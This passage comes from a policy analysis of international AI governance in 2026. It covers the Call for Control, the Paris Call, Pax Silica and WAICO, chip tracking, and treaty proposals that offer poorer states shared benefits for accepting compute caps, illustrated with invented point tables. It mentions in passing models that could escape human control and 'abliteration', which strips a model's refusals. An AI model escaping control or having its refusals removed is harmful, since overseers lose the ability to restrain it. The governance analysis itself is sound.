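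The Call is hard to attack as discriminatory because it names no country, aims its testing requirement at the leading companies, and would have UN members in general design the institution. Under the compute cap that Scher and colleagues drafted, two governments would control lasting changes to the rules. Whether the Call's institution would preserve the existing lead depends on thresholds that nobody has written.

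The signatories also say that governments must strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They do not promise to narrow the gap, and they do not mention chips or money. Kenya could quote this sentence to ask for help if a new safety rule made AI services more expensive. A government that opposed every limit could also quote it to argue that any restriction on frontier models deprives poorer countries of something useful. Access to "benefits" need not include the right to download a model, since a hospital can benefit from one that its government is not allowed to download.

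The safety text includes the complaint about the AI divide, as one would expect if that framing leads to better terms. But Anews reports that Støre's own office stressed unequal access, so the drafters may have included the sentence without any pressure from the Global South.

### The first signatories

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. Thirteen of the countries are Australia, Canada and eleven European states. The other seven are Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Bahrain and Singapore. The seven are a poor sample of the Global South. Singapore, the Emirates and Bahrain are rich. No country from Latin America or South Asia signed, and neither did any country the UN classes as least developed.

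The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent from the first list, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Call remains open to other leaders.

Explaining the decision to sign, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that the risks cross borders and that safeguards therefore need international cooperation, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He also wanted to find ways to involve more countries.

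Most of the seven gave up little by signing. Kenya has no company that trains frontier models, so mandatory testing would give it information about foreign models while others paid for the tests. The Call contains no compute cap, chip register or ban on publishing model weights, any of which might have disadvantaged Kenya. Even the testing requirement is a request to companies, and only governments can make testing compulsory.

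The signatures are still evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the AI-divide framing obstructs agreement. A government convinced that talk of safety was a pretext for keeping poor countries down would be unlikely to have signed an appeal for more oversight, even one that required nothing of it.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call on AI safety and security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

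Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six of these governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. She reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The Paris Call goes into more detail than the Call for Control about what companies should do. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to keep the means to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments and companies agree to work on common methods of evaluation, share information about serious incidents, and give whistleblowers protected channels. The declaration sets no common limit on how much risk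 a company may take, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement.

Countries outside the group get less from it than from the Call for Control. The signatories describe safe AI as "widely available to all" but do not mention the gap between countries. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and to create a public repository, which could contain testing tools and results. An official in Freetown choosing between two open-weight models could use it to check whether anyone had tested them for a particular danger, without Sierra Leone having to build a laboratory.

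Policymakers also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. For a country with no AI developers, this might matter more than the repository. If a model made in California brought down a payment system in Zambia, the banks there would want to be able to sue someone. But recognising the need for clear law does not by itself give them a claim that an American court would enforce.

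The declaration takes a cautious position on open weights. Developers acknowledge both the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Several of the companies that signed publish or host open models, so they had commercial reasons to avoid a ban. Ministries in poorer countries that rely on free models would also benefit from this caution.

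Of the seven governments outside Europe, Australia and Canada that signed in September, only Bahrain also signed in Paris. Kenya and South Africa may not have been invited to sign the Paris Call, so their absence does not show that they objected to its lack of a promise about unequal access. It would be evidence about their views only if they saw the text and declined to sign it. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, did sign, although the text did not include the sentence about the gap.

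### The BRICS summit in New Delhi

The Call for Control was a European initiative that others joined. The BRICS group has no Western members, so its texts are a better guide to what large developing countries choose to emphasise. The group now includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Ethiopia.

At their summit in September 2026, the BRICS leaders declared that AI offers "immense opportunity" for growth and sustainable development. The Irish Times quotes their call for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible while ensuring "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". They want this cooperation to serve a fair future for all countries, "especially those of Global South". Their list of aims includes energy efficiency and economic growth, and ends with "mitigating potential risks".

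These priorities differ from those of the Call for Control, which is mainly about danger and has one sentence on access. But the quoted passage does not describe safety rules as discrimination or mention export controls, though China, Russia and Iran all had reason to bring them up. Declarations of this kind need everyone's agreement. India and the Emirates, which have joined an American-led technology group, may have preferred milder language, or the others may not have thought an AI passage worth arguing over.

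South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further in his speech at the summit, backing Amodei's call for external checks on AI companies and government oversight. He also said AI could help to reduce inequality, poverty and underdevelopment, and that people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". Little more than a week later he signed the Call for Control.

Ramaphosa evidently saw no contradiction between demanding the benefits of AI and wanting outsiders to inspect the companies that make it. His position counts against the view that the language of development commits a government to oppose safety measures. However, the checks he endorsed in Amodei's plan would fall on American companies, and The Irish Times does not report him endorsing the plan's restrictions on chip sales to China. He has not had to say whether he would accept inspectors in a South African data centre.

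### Speeches at the United Nations

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN's annual debate in September 2026, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes what several of them wanted.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, spoke at a Security Council session on 23 September that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also attended. She said that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or mere recipients of standards they had too little part in shaping. She was demanding a part in writing the standards rather than rejecting standards as such. The draft compute cap would not satisfy that demand, since only its two-member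 council would vote, but an institution designed by UN members might.

Advocates of safety rules could cite John Briceño, Belize's prime minister, who said that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services, while poorly governed AI could deepen inequality and expose critical systems. On this view, a lack of rules can also widen the AI divide. But he warned against dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", so he would presumably object even to good rules written only by a few rich countries.

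India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides. According to Outlook India, he urged developing countries to use their existing platforms so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", and to share tools they had developed. India was not on the first list of signatories. It may have found the Call's sentence on access too weak, but its absence could equally reflect its habit of avoiding initiatives it did not help to write, or its ties with Washington. Jaishankar's reported remarks are not enough to establish the reason.

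UN experts have given these governments a reason to care about the dangers of AI as well as access to it. Outlook India reports that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident involving AI agents and described a potential loss of human control as a collective-security concern. Officials in Kinshasa may accept such a warning more easily from a UN panel than from an American company that also wants chip controls. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call for Control and told the UN that developing countries should have an equal voice on AI risks.

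The World Bank estimated in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade. The International Monetary Fund's July estimate was much more modest, with AI adding about 4% to the economy of sub-Saharan Africa over ten years. The World Bank's estimate depends on quick progress with electricity, internet connections and skills. A cap on the largest training runs would not prevent that progress, so a finance minister could believe the World Bank's forecast and still accept a cap if smaller models were enough for most of the gains.

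That same week, President Donald Trump called AI risks a "hoax" and told the UN that people had exaggerated them, as they had climate change. Of the speakers Reuters quotes, only Trump, the leader of the richest country present, rejected the case for safety rules. A few speeches cannot represent the views of 128 delegations, but they show that some governments combine complaints about inequality with support for regulation.

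Their citizens' views are harder to establish. The Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026) cites recent polling by the American Pew Research Center, which found that people in middle-income countries increasingly trust China on AI and AI regulation. That trust may help China recruit members for its new organisation. But it is weak evidence of whether the public in Kenya or Indonesia would accept a compute cap, because people can trust China to regulate AI without agreeing on how strict the rules should be.

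### Pax Silica and WAICO

Governments also have to consider which of the two big powers they might offend. The United States launched Pax Silica with six partners in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of Pax Silica's founding declaration by August 2026. A separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35. No African country has joined Pax Silica itself.

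The 35 signatories of the June statement agreed to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation and to expand access to computing power and data centres, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). So far the group has produced little that a member could lose by leaving. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, supports the initiative but finds few tangible results apart from the June statement, and he notes complaints that it is non-binding and centred on the United States.

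China's answer is WAICO, founded in Shanghai in July. The table compares membership of the two groups with signatures on the two calls. The signatures come from the Finnish and Dutch governments' lists. Reports conflict on whether South Africa joined WAICO, and the status of several other countries is unconfirmed.

| Country | WAICO | Pax Silica | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
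| Bahrain | Unconfirmed | No, but signed the June statement | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No |
| India | No, as of August | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | No |
| Sierra Leone | Unconfirmed | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No, but considering it in October | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Reports differ | No | Yes | No |
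| Türkiye | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No, as of August | Yes | Yes | No |

Belonging to either camp did not determine how a country responded to the Call for Control. Singapore, the Emirates and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica and signed, but India belongs to it and did not. Eight of the group's twenty members signed despite Trump's hostility to safety rules, based on a comparison of the Call's signatories with the June membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

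On the Chinese side, at least thirty of WAICO's 38 signatories did not sign the Call at its launch. The AI-divide framing may have obstructed agreement, but the pattern could equally be explained by Norway and Finland having mostly approached governments they already worked with. Kazakhstan signed both, so joining WAICO does not rule out support for international oversight.

### Kazakhstan's three signatures

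Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the AI Opportunity Statement the same day, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). The statement endorses growth over strict regulation. Three weeks later Kazakhstan's AI minister was in Shanghai for the founding of WAICO, an organisation meant to narrow technological gaps, which Kazakhstan joined. In September President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing of frontier models.

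These positions can be compatible, since a light testing requirement need not slow growth. But a government that saw each text as a firm commitment would have thought longer about how they fit together. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging."

Investment explains much of the hedging. Kazakhstan has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley", and local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Joining both groups protects both sources of investment. This supports the view that governments follow their interests and choose their language to match.

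The wording of these agreements makes it easy for a government to sign several. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) notes that the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding. WAICO's founding agreement creates a formal organisation, but Kazakhstan's published summary of it mentions no commitments on sharing data, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology. Kazakhstan could therefore join both without changing how any data centre operated.

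### Washington's warning

In August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that Pax Silica might be incompatible with competing initiatives. The draft told governments to "choose deliberately" and added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances*. The letter had not been sent at that point. By October the department was making a similar point publicly, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence".

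The warning has a reasonable basis. Pax Silica members are supposed to protect sensitive technology and screen investments, and technology could leak through a member that also shared a data centre with Chinese partners. The Times of Central Asia notes that the risk depends on the project and is greater for chips and data than for minerals. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Expelling it would therefore harm the United States, which gives Kazakhstan a protection that Zambia or Laos would lack.

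If applied broadly, the warning would give developing countries a stronger argument that American policy is discriminatory. A company in Almaty could lose access to advanced chips because its government attended meetings in Shanghai, even if the company had taken every security precaution. Access would then depend on political loyalty rather than on how the chips would be used.

It could also make a capability limit harder to run. Verification requires access to data centres on both sides, and countries trusted by both Washington and Beijing would be useful hosts for an inspectorate or shared testing. If countries have to choose a side, fewer will be trusted by both. The State Department's phrase is obviously aimed at WAICO, but it is vague enough that American officials could also apply it to a future UN institution.

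Many governments do not want to choose between the United States and China. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country should be able to belong to both camps and "choose the best system". The Saudi start-up Humain built a platform on an open Chinese model, and Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. China has also won considerable goodwill through its funding. AidData, a research group at William & Mary in the United States, found Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. A government that borrows from China for its networks and buys chips from an American company has little to gain from a treaty that either power strongly opposes.

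### Chip tracking in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates went beyond signing and proposed that Pax Silica adopt a system for verifying where advanced American chips are, who controls them, and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The Abu Dhabi company G42 had announced the underlying framework in February. The framework would monitor chips continuously, rather than through periodic audits, and keep a cryptographic record.

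Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would need similar information. A government outside the West has thus volunteered for one of the more intrusive parts of a capability limit, although the United States has offered the Emirates no comparable information about chips in Texas. The Emirates presumably accepted these unequal terms because they improved its chance of continuing to buy the chips.

The example has weaknesses. The Emirates is rich and has close ties to the United States, and G42 would benefit if other countries adopted its system. Tracking chips also does not limit how large a model their owners may train. The Emirates has its own developers, so a low cap on training would hurt it far more than tracking does. A country with few chips, such as Kenya, has much less to offer in exchange for access.

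Still, the proposal suggests a harder test for the governments that signed in September. Singapore and the Emirates could agree to refuse data-centre space to any developer that skipped independent testing, though they would lose customers, including some American or Chinese companies with political connections. Kenya and South Africa could agree to report their larger clusters of chips if the United States and China reported theirs. Either promise would show more about what these governments will accept than another declaration in New York or Paris would.

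## Sharing benefits in return for restraint

The governments that signed calls for oversight in September and November gave up very little, so nobody needed to compensate them. A compute cap with inspectors would require them to give up more, and its supporters could offer compensation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit-sharing broadly, as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. A government might do this out of charity or to win customers. When benefit-sharing is part of a capability limit, a country receives the benefits in exchange for accepting the limit and loses them if it breaks it.

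A country won't admit inspectors in exchange for something it can already get. Dennis and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by January 2025, and that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Llama 2. An offer therefore has to go well beyond what the market supplies.

### What members could offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production. Governments and companies can share the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. They also suggest "sharing governance", which means sharing a part in decisions. The table splits some of these categories further. For example, it separates shipped chips from rented computing power, because a supplier can cut off rented computing power more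 easily than it can recover chips if a country breaks a deal.

| Benefit | How useful it is | Whether members can withhold it from others | Whether it spreads the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Very, since the recipient can spend it on anything | Yes, but they can't recover past payments | Hardly, unless it buys chips for a secret project |
| Training | Useful after some years, if the trained people stay | Yes at first, but people keep their skills | A little |
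| Remote compute | Useful where the internet connection is reliable | Yes, at any moment | Somewhat, though the provider can watch for large training runs |
| Chips | Very, for a country with electricity and engineers | Only until delivery | Yes, if they end up in a hidden cluster |
| Model access | Useful at once to anyone with a connection | Yes, at any moment | Somewhat, though filters and account checks help |
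| Model weights | Very, since nobody can switch the model off | No, once someone has leaked or published them | Yes, more than anything else if the model is dangerous |
| A seat in decisions | Pays for nothing directly but helps to protect the other benefits | Yes | Hardly, unless delegates learn technical secrets |

Money is the most flexible benefit, since a health ministry could spend it on clinics that have nothing to do with AI. But rich countries have often promised money and not paid it. The United Nations has long asked them to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded this in 2023. AI companies could pay instead. Under the Windfall Clause, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, developers would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. It is easier for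 developers to promise profits they don't have yet, but governments can't include those profits in next year's budget.

Cheaper access to models could be worth a lot to users and cost the supplier little. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a moderate month's use of an advanced model cost about $18, which was 17% of monthly economic output per person in Ethiopia and 9% in India. A subsidy would help a lot at those prices, but prices have been falling fast, and the subsidy's value would fall with them. A subsidy is also useless to the third of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection. Paying for cables and power lines would help them more and add little danger, but the recipient would have no reason to keep complying once the cables were laid, because nobody could take them back.

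Giving countries remote access to compute is safer than shipping them chips. The provider can raise, lower or end a country's allocation, and can check whether a customer seems to be training a high-risk model. With shipped chips, members would depend on inspections or on hardware controls that engineers have not yet proven reliable.

A more cautious approach is to offer finished applications. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. CNAS (2025) advises the US government to support useful applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". An agriculture ministry that has a good tool for spotting crop disease may lose interest in buying thousands of chips. But CNAS pairs this advice with a recommendation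 to enforce export controls more strictly, and a government that wants independence will notice that the offer also protects the American lead.

Of the benefits in the table, remote compute and model access are easy to withdraw. That helps enforce a deal, but a recipient who fears losing them will value them less. Chips and weights are hard to take away, which makes them more valuable to the recipient but also more damaging if the deal fails.

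### The participation condition

A government that compares joining with staying out will join if:

shared benefits + risk reduction that depends on its joining > capability forgone + cost of inspection + outside option

The forgone capability is the value of the models the country would otherwise build, or of the chance to build them. The burden of inspection includes staff, delays and the risk that inspectors learn secrets. The outside option is whatever else the country can get by refusing, such as chips from a supplier that doesn't ask how they will be used. It excludes the forgone capability, which is already counted. Sanctions reduce the value of the outside option and can make it negative.

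If the United States and China stop training models that could escape human control, Zambia becomes safer whether it signs the agreement or not, so that safety is not a benefit of signing. The only safety that counts is the extra amount its own signature produces, and for a country with few chips that is close to nothing. Such a country can sincerely want the limit and still prefer to leave the inspections and paperwork to others. If enough countries with large data centres reason the same way, developers will be able to move there and everyone will lose the safety.

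Economists call this free-riding. One remedy is a side payment, a transfer from countries that want a treaty to countries that would otherwise stay out. The economist Scott Barrett analysed such payments in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001). No world government can force states into a treaty, so he looks for treaties that each member would rather stay in than leave. In his model, side payments do little to increase participation when countries are all alike, because a country that pays others to join makes its own membership more expensive and would do better to leave and let someone else pay.

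Payments work better when countries differ greatly, because some then gain so little from the treaty that they will clearly never join unpaid. The countries with the most to gain therefore have a reason to pay them to join. Barrett also argues, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that the ozone fund worked alongside the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade. The threat made staying out expensive, and the fund ensured that poorer countries didn't lose by joining.

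AI fits the case of unequal countries, since a few states hold most of the chips and models while many have almost nothing to restrain. But the paying states will pay only if a country's membership is worth more to them than the payment. Brazil could ask for a good deal because it has data centres, but a scheme based purely on bargaining would pay Laos very little. Such a scheme would also give every country a reason to appear somewhat dangerous before negotiations began.

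*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a different reason for sharing benefits: everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should share in the benefits. That argument supports paying Laos regardless of its bargaining power. But a negotiator can't use it to work out how much to pay, and it applies just as much if Laos refuses to sign. People who say that benefit-sharing will "bring in the Global South" often combine the two arguments without noticing that they favour different countries.

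### Three invented states

The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. The offer combines money, training, and access to models and compute. Each point is worth the same amount of money, and a state joins if its total is above zero.

| Invented value, in points | State with no frontier developer | State that wants a developer | Rival frontier power |
|---|---|---|---|
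| Shared benefits | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Risk reduction that depends on its joining | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| Capability forgone | −1 | −15 | −100 |
| Cost of inspection | −1 | −3 | −20 |
| Outside option | −3 | −5 | −10 |
| **Total** | **+5** | **−6** | **−50** |

The state with no developer joins easily because it gives up only a remote chance of training a large model, and the benefits are worth more than anything it could get by refusing. The state that wants a developer has engineers, a half-built data centre and a prime minister who has promised a national model. It needs a little over 6 more points to join, which members could plausibly provide by offering reserved computing power or a place for its scientists in a joint laboratory.

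Both states demand larger benefits to accept the deal when they can use free models or buy from a second supplier. Suppose open-weight models improve until they do most of what the members' hosted models do. A state can then refuse the deal and still have good AI, so its outside option rises by 4 points. Suppose also that a power outside the agreement starts selling cheap chips and training, with no inspections. The outside option then rises by another 4 points for the state with no developer and by another 6 for the more ambitious state, which has more use for the chips. The second table shows the benefits each state would then demand.

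| Invented situation | State with no frontier developer | State that wants a developer |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | More than 5 | More than 20 |
| Good free models | More than 9 | More than 24 |
| Good free models and a second supplier | More than 13 | More than 30 |

The offers of 10 and 14 now attract neither state. The time a free model lags behind the frontier therefore affects how much members must offer states to join the treaty, as well as how safe the treaty is. With a lag of six months, members can offer only a short head start. If the lag were five years, or if developers stopped publishing dangerous models, access to the members' models would be a much more attractive reward.

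The rival frontier power would gain little from access to others' models because it already has good ones. Persuading it with benefits alone would take more than 50 extra points, on top of the 20 already offered. The benefits it would value most are advanced chips and the weights of better models, and sharing those could increase the danger the treaty is meant to contain.

The rival could need fewer extra benefits if the leading power also restrained itself. The table assumes that the leader would keep its lead, so the rival would give up the technology and also lose the race. If the leader accepted the same limit and gave up its most advanced models, the rival's loss might fall from 100 points to 45, which would bring its total to +5 with no extra benefits. Stronger evidence of danger could also persuade the rival, which would join even on unequal terms if it came to value the risk reduction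 at more than 110 points instead of 60. On these figures, offering China training courses and cheap access to American models would probably do little to change its decision.

The order of negotiations matters too, because the rival may also be the second supplier. If it joined and stopped selling to non-members, members could offer each state with no developer 4 points less to join. With 20 such states, members would save 80 points, more than the rival's 50-point shortfall. The rival could make the same calculation and demand part of the saving.

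### Four proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that researchers mostly expect states to join in order to reduce risk. The researchers also propose incentives, such as a joint research laboratory or a share of AI resources and technology. Four of the proposals differ considerably in how much these benefits depend on restraint.

| Proposal | What states receive | On what condition | Who enforces it |
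|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | A choice of model access, computing power, training and cash, plus access to chips | They regulate frontier AI at home and don't help non-members to evade the rules | Member states, through inspections, peer review and expulsion |
| Jurisdictional certification | Access to members' markets and AI inputs, and help with monitoring | An international body certifies that their regulation works | Member states, through their own trade laws |
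| MAGIC | Scientific results, and later a share of economic gains | They ban advanced AI development outside one shared facility | Member states, which check each other and restrict chip exports |
| Draft compute-cap treaty of 2023 | A promise to work out how to distribute benefits | None, since the benefits are to go to the whole world | Each state, until members negotiate an agency |

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title and inspiration from Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal. The United States and its democratic allies would be the core members, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted all the commitments. The safety rules would cover only models with dangerous abilities, so a Kenyan company with an ordinary translation model would not have to report anything to anyone abroad. An international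 body would write standards, and each state would turn them into law or risk losing access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe wants recipient states to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and he expects their needs to differ. One might choose cash, and another might choose computing power reserved for running models. He admits that earlier programmes of this kind disappointed many people in the Global South, but he names no sum or formula. He also suggests that Chips for Peace could begin as a club of countries that coordinate export controls, with procedures to restrain its most powerful members. That would be practical, but the controls would then come before the benefits, an arrangement familiar to countries that spent decades complaining about the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

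Chips for Peace depends on control of hardware. O'Keefe says the proposal would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement. China would then be in the position of the second supplier in the invented example. O'Keefe leaves open whether members should admit China.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies mainly on trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, if they had adequate AI laws and could enforce them. Its standards might require a licence for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes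 a narrower version, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips.

The model for certification is civil aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and if American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can keep its airlines out. Trager and colleagues would add a rule that a country must write the AI trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a violator usually takes effort and reduces trade, so each government waits for another to act. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and a government would have to make an effort not to impose it. If a country with a very large market left, though, others might follow, and the restrictions could unravel.

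Certification would put pressure on the states that want to sell AI, which are the ones a limit most needs to restrain. It offers less to a country with no AI exports. Such a country could save the expense of a regulator by having the international body monitor its companies, but it would save little if it had no companies to monitor. The scheme's effects also depend on how customs officers interpret "made with AI". If a mine in Zambia used an uncertified model to plan its copper shipments, a strict importer might turn the copper away, so a rule about frontier models would threaten an ordinary export. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out military projects, which a rival power would be least willing to give up.

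Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One highly secure international facility would develop advanced AI, and members would ban everyone else from training models above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. All countries could join. The consortium would begin with narrow scientific systems, perhaps for finding medicines, and would pass on results it judged safe. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the economic gains.

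Medical discoveries cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Hausenloy and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it also gives countries a reason not to join. Once MAGIC had published a cancer treatment, doctors in non-member countries could use it, and few people would want to stop them. The economic gains would be easier to reserve for members, but they might not arrive for decades, if at all. Members would give up advanced AI immediately, and most might never see the facility's research, because under the plan many countries would join the ban but few would take part in the most sensitive work. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the plan is politically feasible.

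*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) makes the least substantial offer. In Article VII's single sentence, states promise to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It doesn't specify an amount, a date or who would pay. Since the benefits are meant for the whole world, a country could refuse the treaty and still claim its share. Similarly vague promises in older treaties led to decades of argument.

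Miotti's draft is fairer in another respect. Its starting cap is 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it also forbids states to possess or use models above the cap. American and Chinese companies would have to retire their existing models above the cap, so the treaty would not preserve their lead. This might matter more to India than any benefit article. It would also make Washington much less likely to accept the treaty, which offers it only safety in return. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two small countries could bring it into force without restraining anyone important. Any member could leave with six months' notice.

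None of the four proposals specifies a sum, so a finance ministry could not yet work out whether joining would leave its country better off.

### Promises that members can break

The suspension of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 gives recipients good reason to doubt promises of access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them can end up more dependent and vulnerable than if it had never received them.

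Doubt reduces what an offer is worth. If the state with no developer thinks there is a 40% chance that members will break their promise, it should value the hypothetical offer of 10 points at 6. That is still enough in the original example, but not once good free models exist, because the state then demands more than 9. The members would have to offer more to make up for their reputation, or find a way to make the promise believable.

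Paying part of the money into an independent fund before the restrictions begin would help, since the payers could not easily take it back. The agreement could also require six or twelve months' notice before any cut-off of access to models, except in emergencies, and let a panel that includes recipient countries decide whether a violation has occurred. Buying the same service from companies in two or more countries would protect a user against a sudden decision by one government. A US president could still order American companies to cut access, but doing so would openly break the agreement and release the recipients from their own promises.

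Each side fears that the other will break the agreement. O'Keefe worries that a state might collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Providing benefits in stages could limit each side's losses. For example, a year of verified compliance could release the next year's money or computing power. Members could also put shared chips in a regional centre that neither the supplier nor the recipient controlled alone. These arrangements suit money and remote computing power but don't work for model weights, because a recipient has the whole model once it copies the file.

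### Conditions that resemble the old restrictions

Offering benefits with conditions attached can resemble an export control. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could abuse such offers. It could first restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, and then offer to relax the restriction for countries that sign an agreement protecting its lead. The powerful state would present this as generous, although the signatories would only be getting back part of what they had before.

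The participation condition does not distinguish threats from benefits, because taking 3 points from a state's outside option has the same effect on its decision as adding 3 points to its benefits. Threats cost less, so negotiators will be tempted to use them. It is better to compare the agreement with a world that had neither the capability limit nor the export controls. If Brazil would be better off under the agreement than in that world, counting its greater safety, it has received a real benefit. If it is better off only than it would be under the November 2026 chip rule, what it has received in return for restraint is mostly relief from Washington's own policy.

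A condition is easier to defend if it addresses the danger, such as a rule that a data centre must protect its chips from theft. Dennis and colleagues mention possible conditions that do not, such as having to use the provider's cloud service exclusively or promising not to develop a competing model. They compare these with restrictive patent terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology they were given in green-technology projects under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A condition is also easier to defend if the donors accept it themselves.

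Donors' motives will still be mixed. O'Keefe argues that sharing benefits is a moral imperative and would also give developing countries an alternative to Chinese technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. Recipients can accept mixed motives, but they need terms that continue to hold when the rivalry changes, because an aid programme designed to outbid China might end if China stopped competing.

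Members could weaken the charge of discrimination further by making some benefits unconditional. Internet cables, medical tools and safety warnings could go to every poor country, while chips and access to the most capable models would go only to members. Members would give up some bargaining power, but threatening to withhold a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis would be an ugly way to enforce a compute cap, and most governments would probably not carry out the threat.

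### Sharing that spreads the danger

Shared computing power can help criminals as well as hospitals. Access to capable models carries a similar risk, and the research on nuclear assistance gives some reason to think that even well-meant help can advance a weapons programme. Dennis and colleagues accept that some forms of benefit-sharing could do more harm than good.

Resources can also change what a state wants. In some models of technological competition, a country far behind does not bother to race, but one that has received enough help to have a chance of winning might. In the invented example, suppose that members offer the state that wants a developer chips worth 7 points. That alone would close its gap of 6. If the chips also raise the value of building a forbidden model from 15 points to 23, however, the total falls from −6 to −7, and the offer makes the problem worse.

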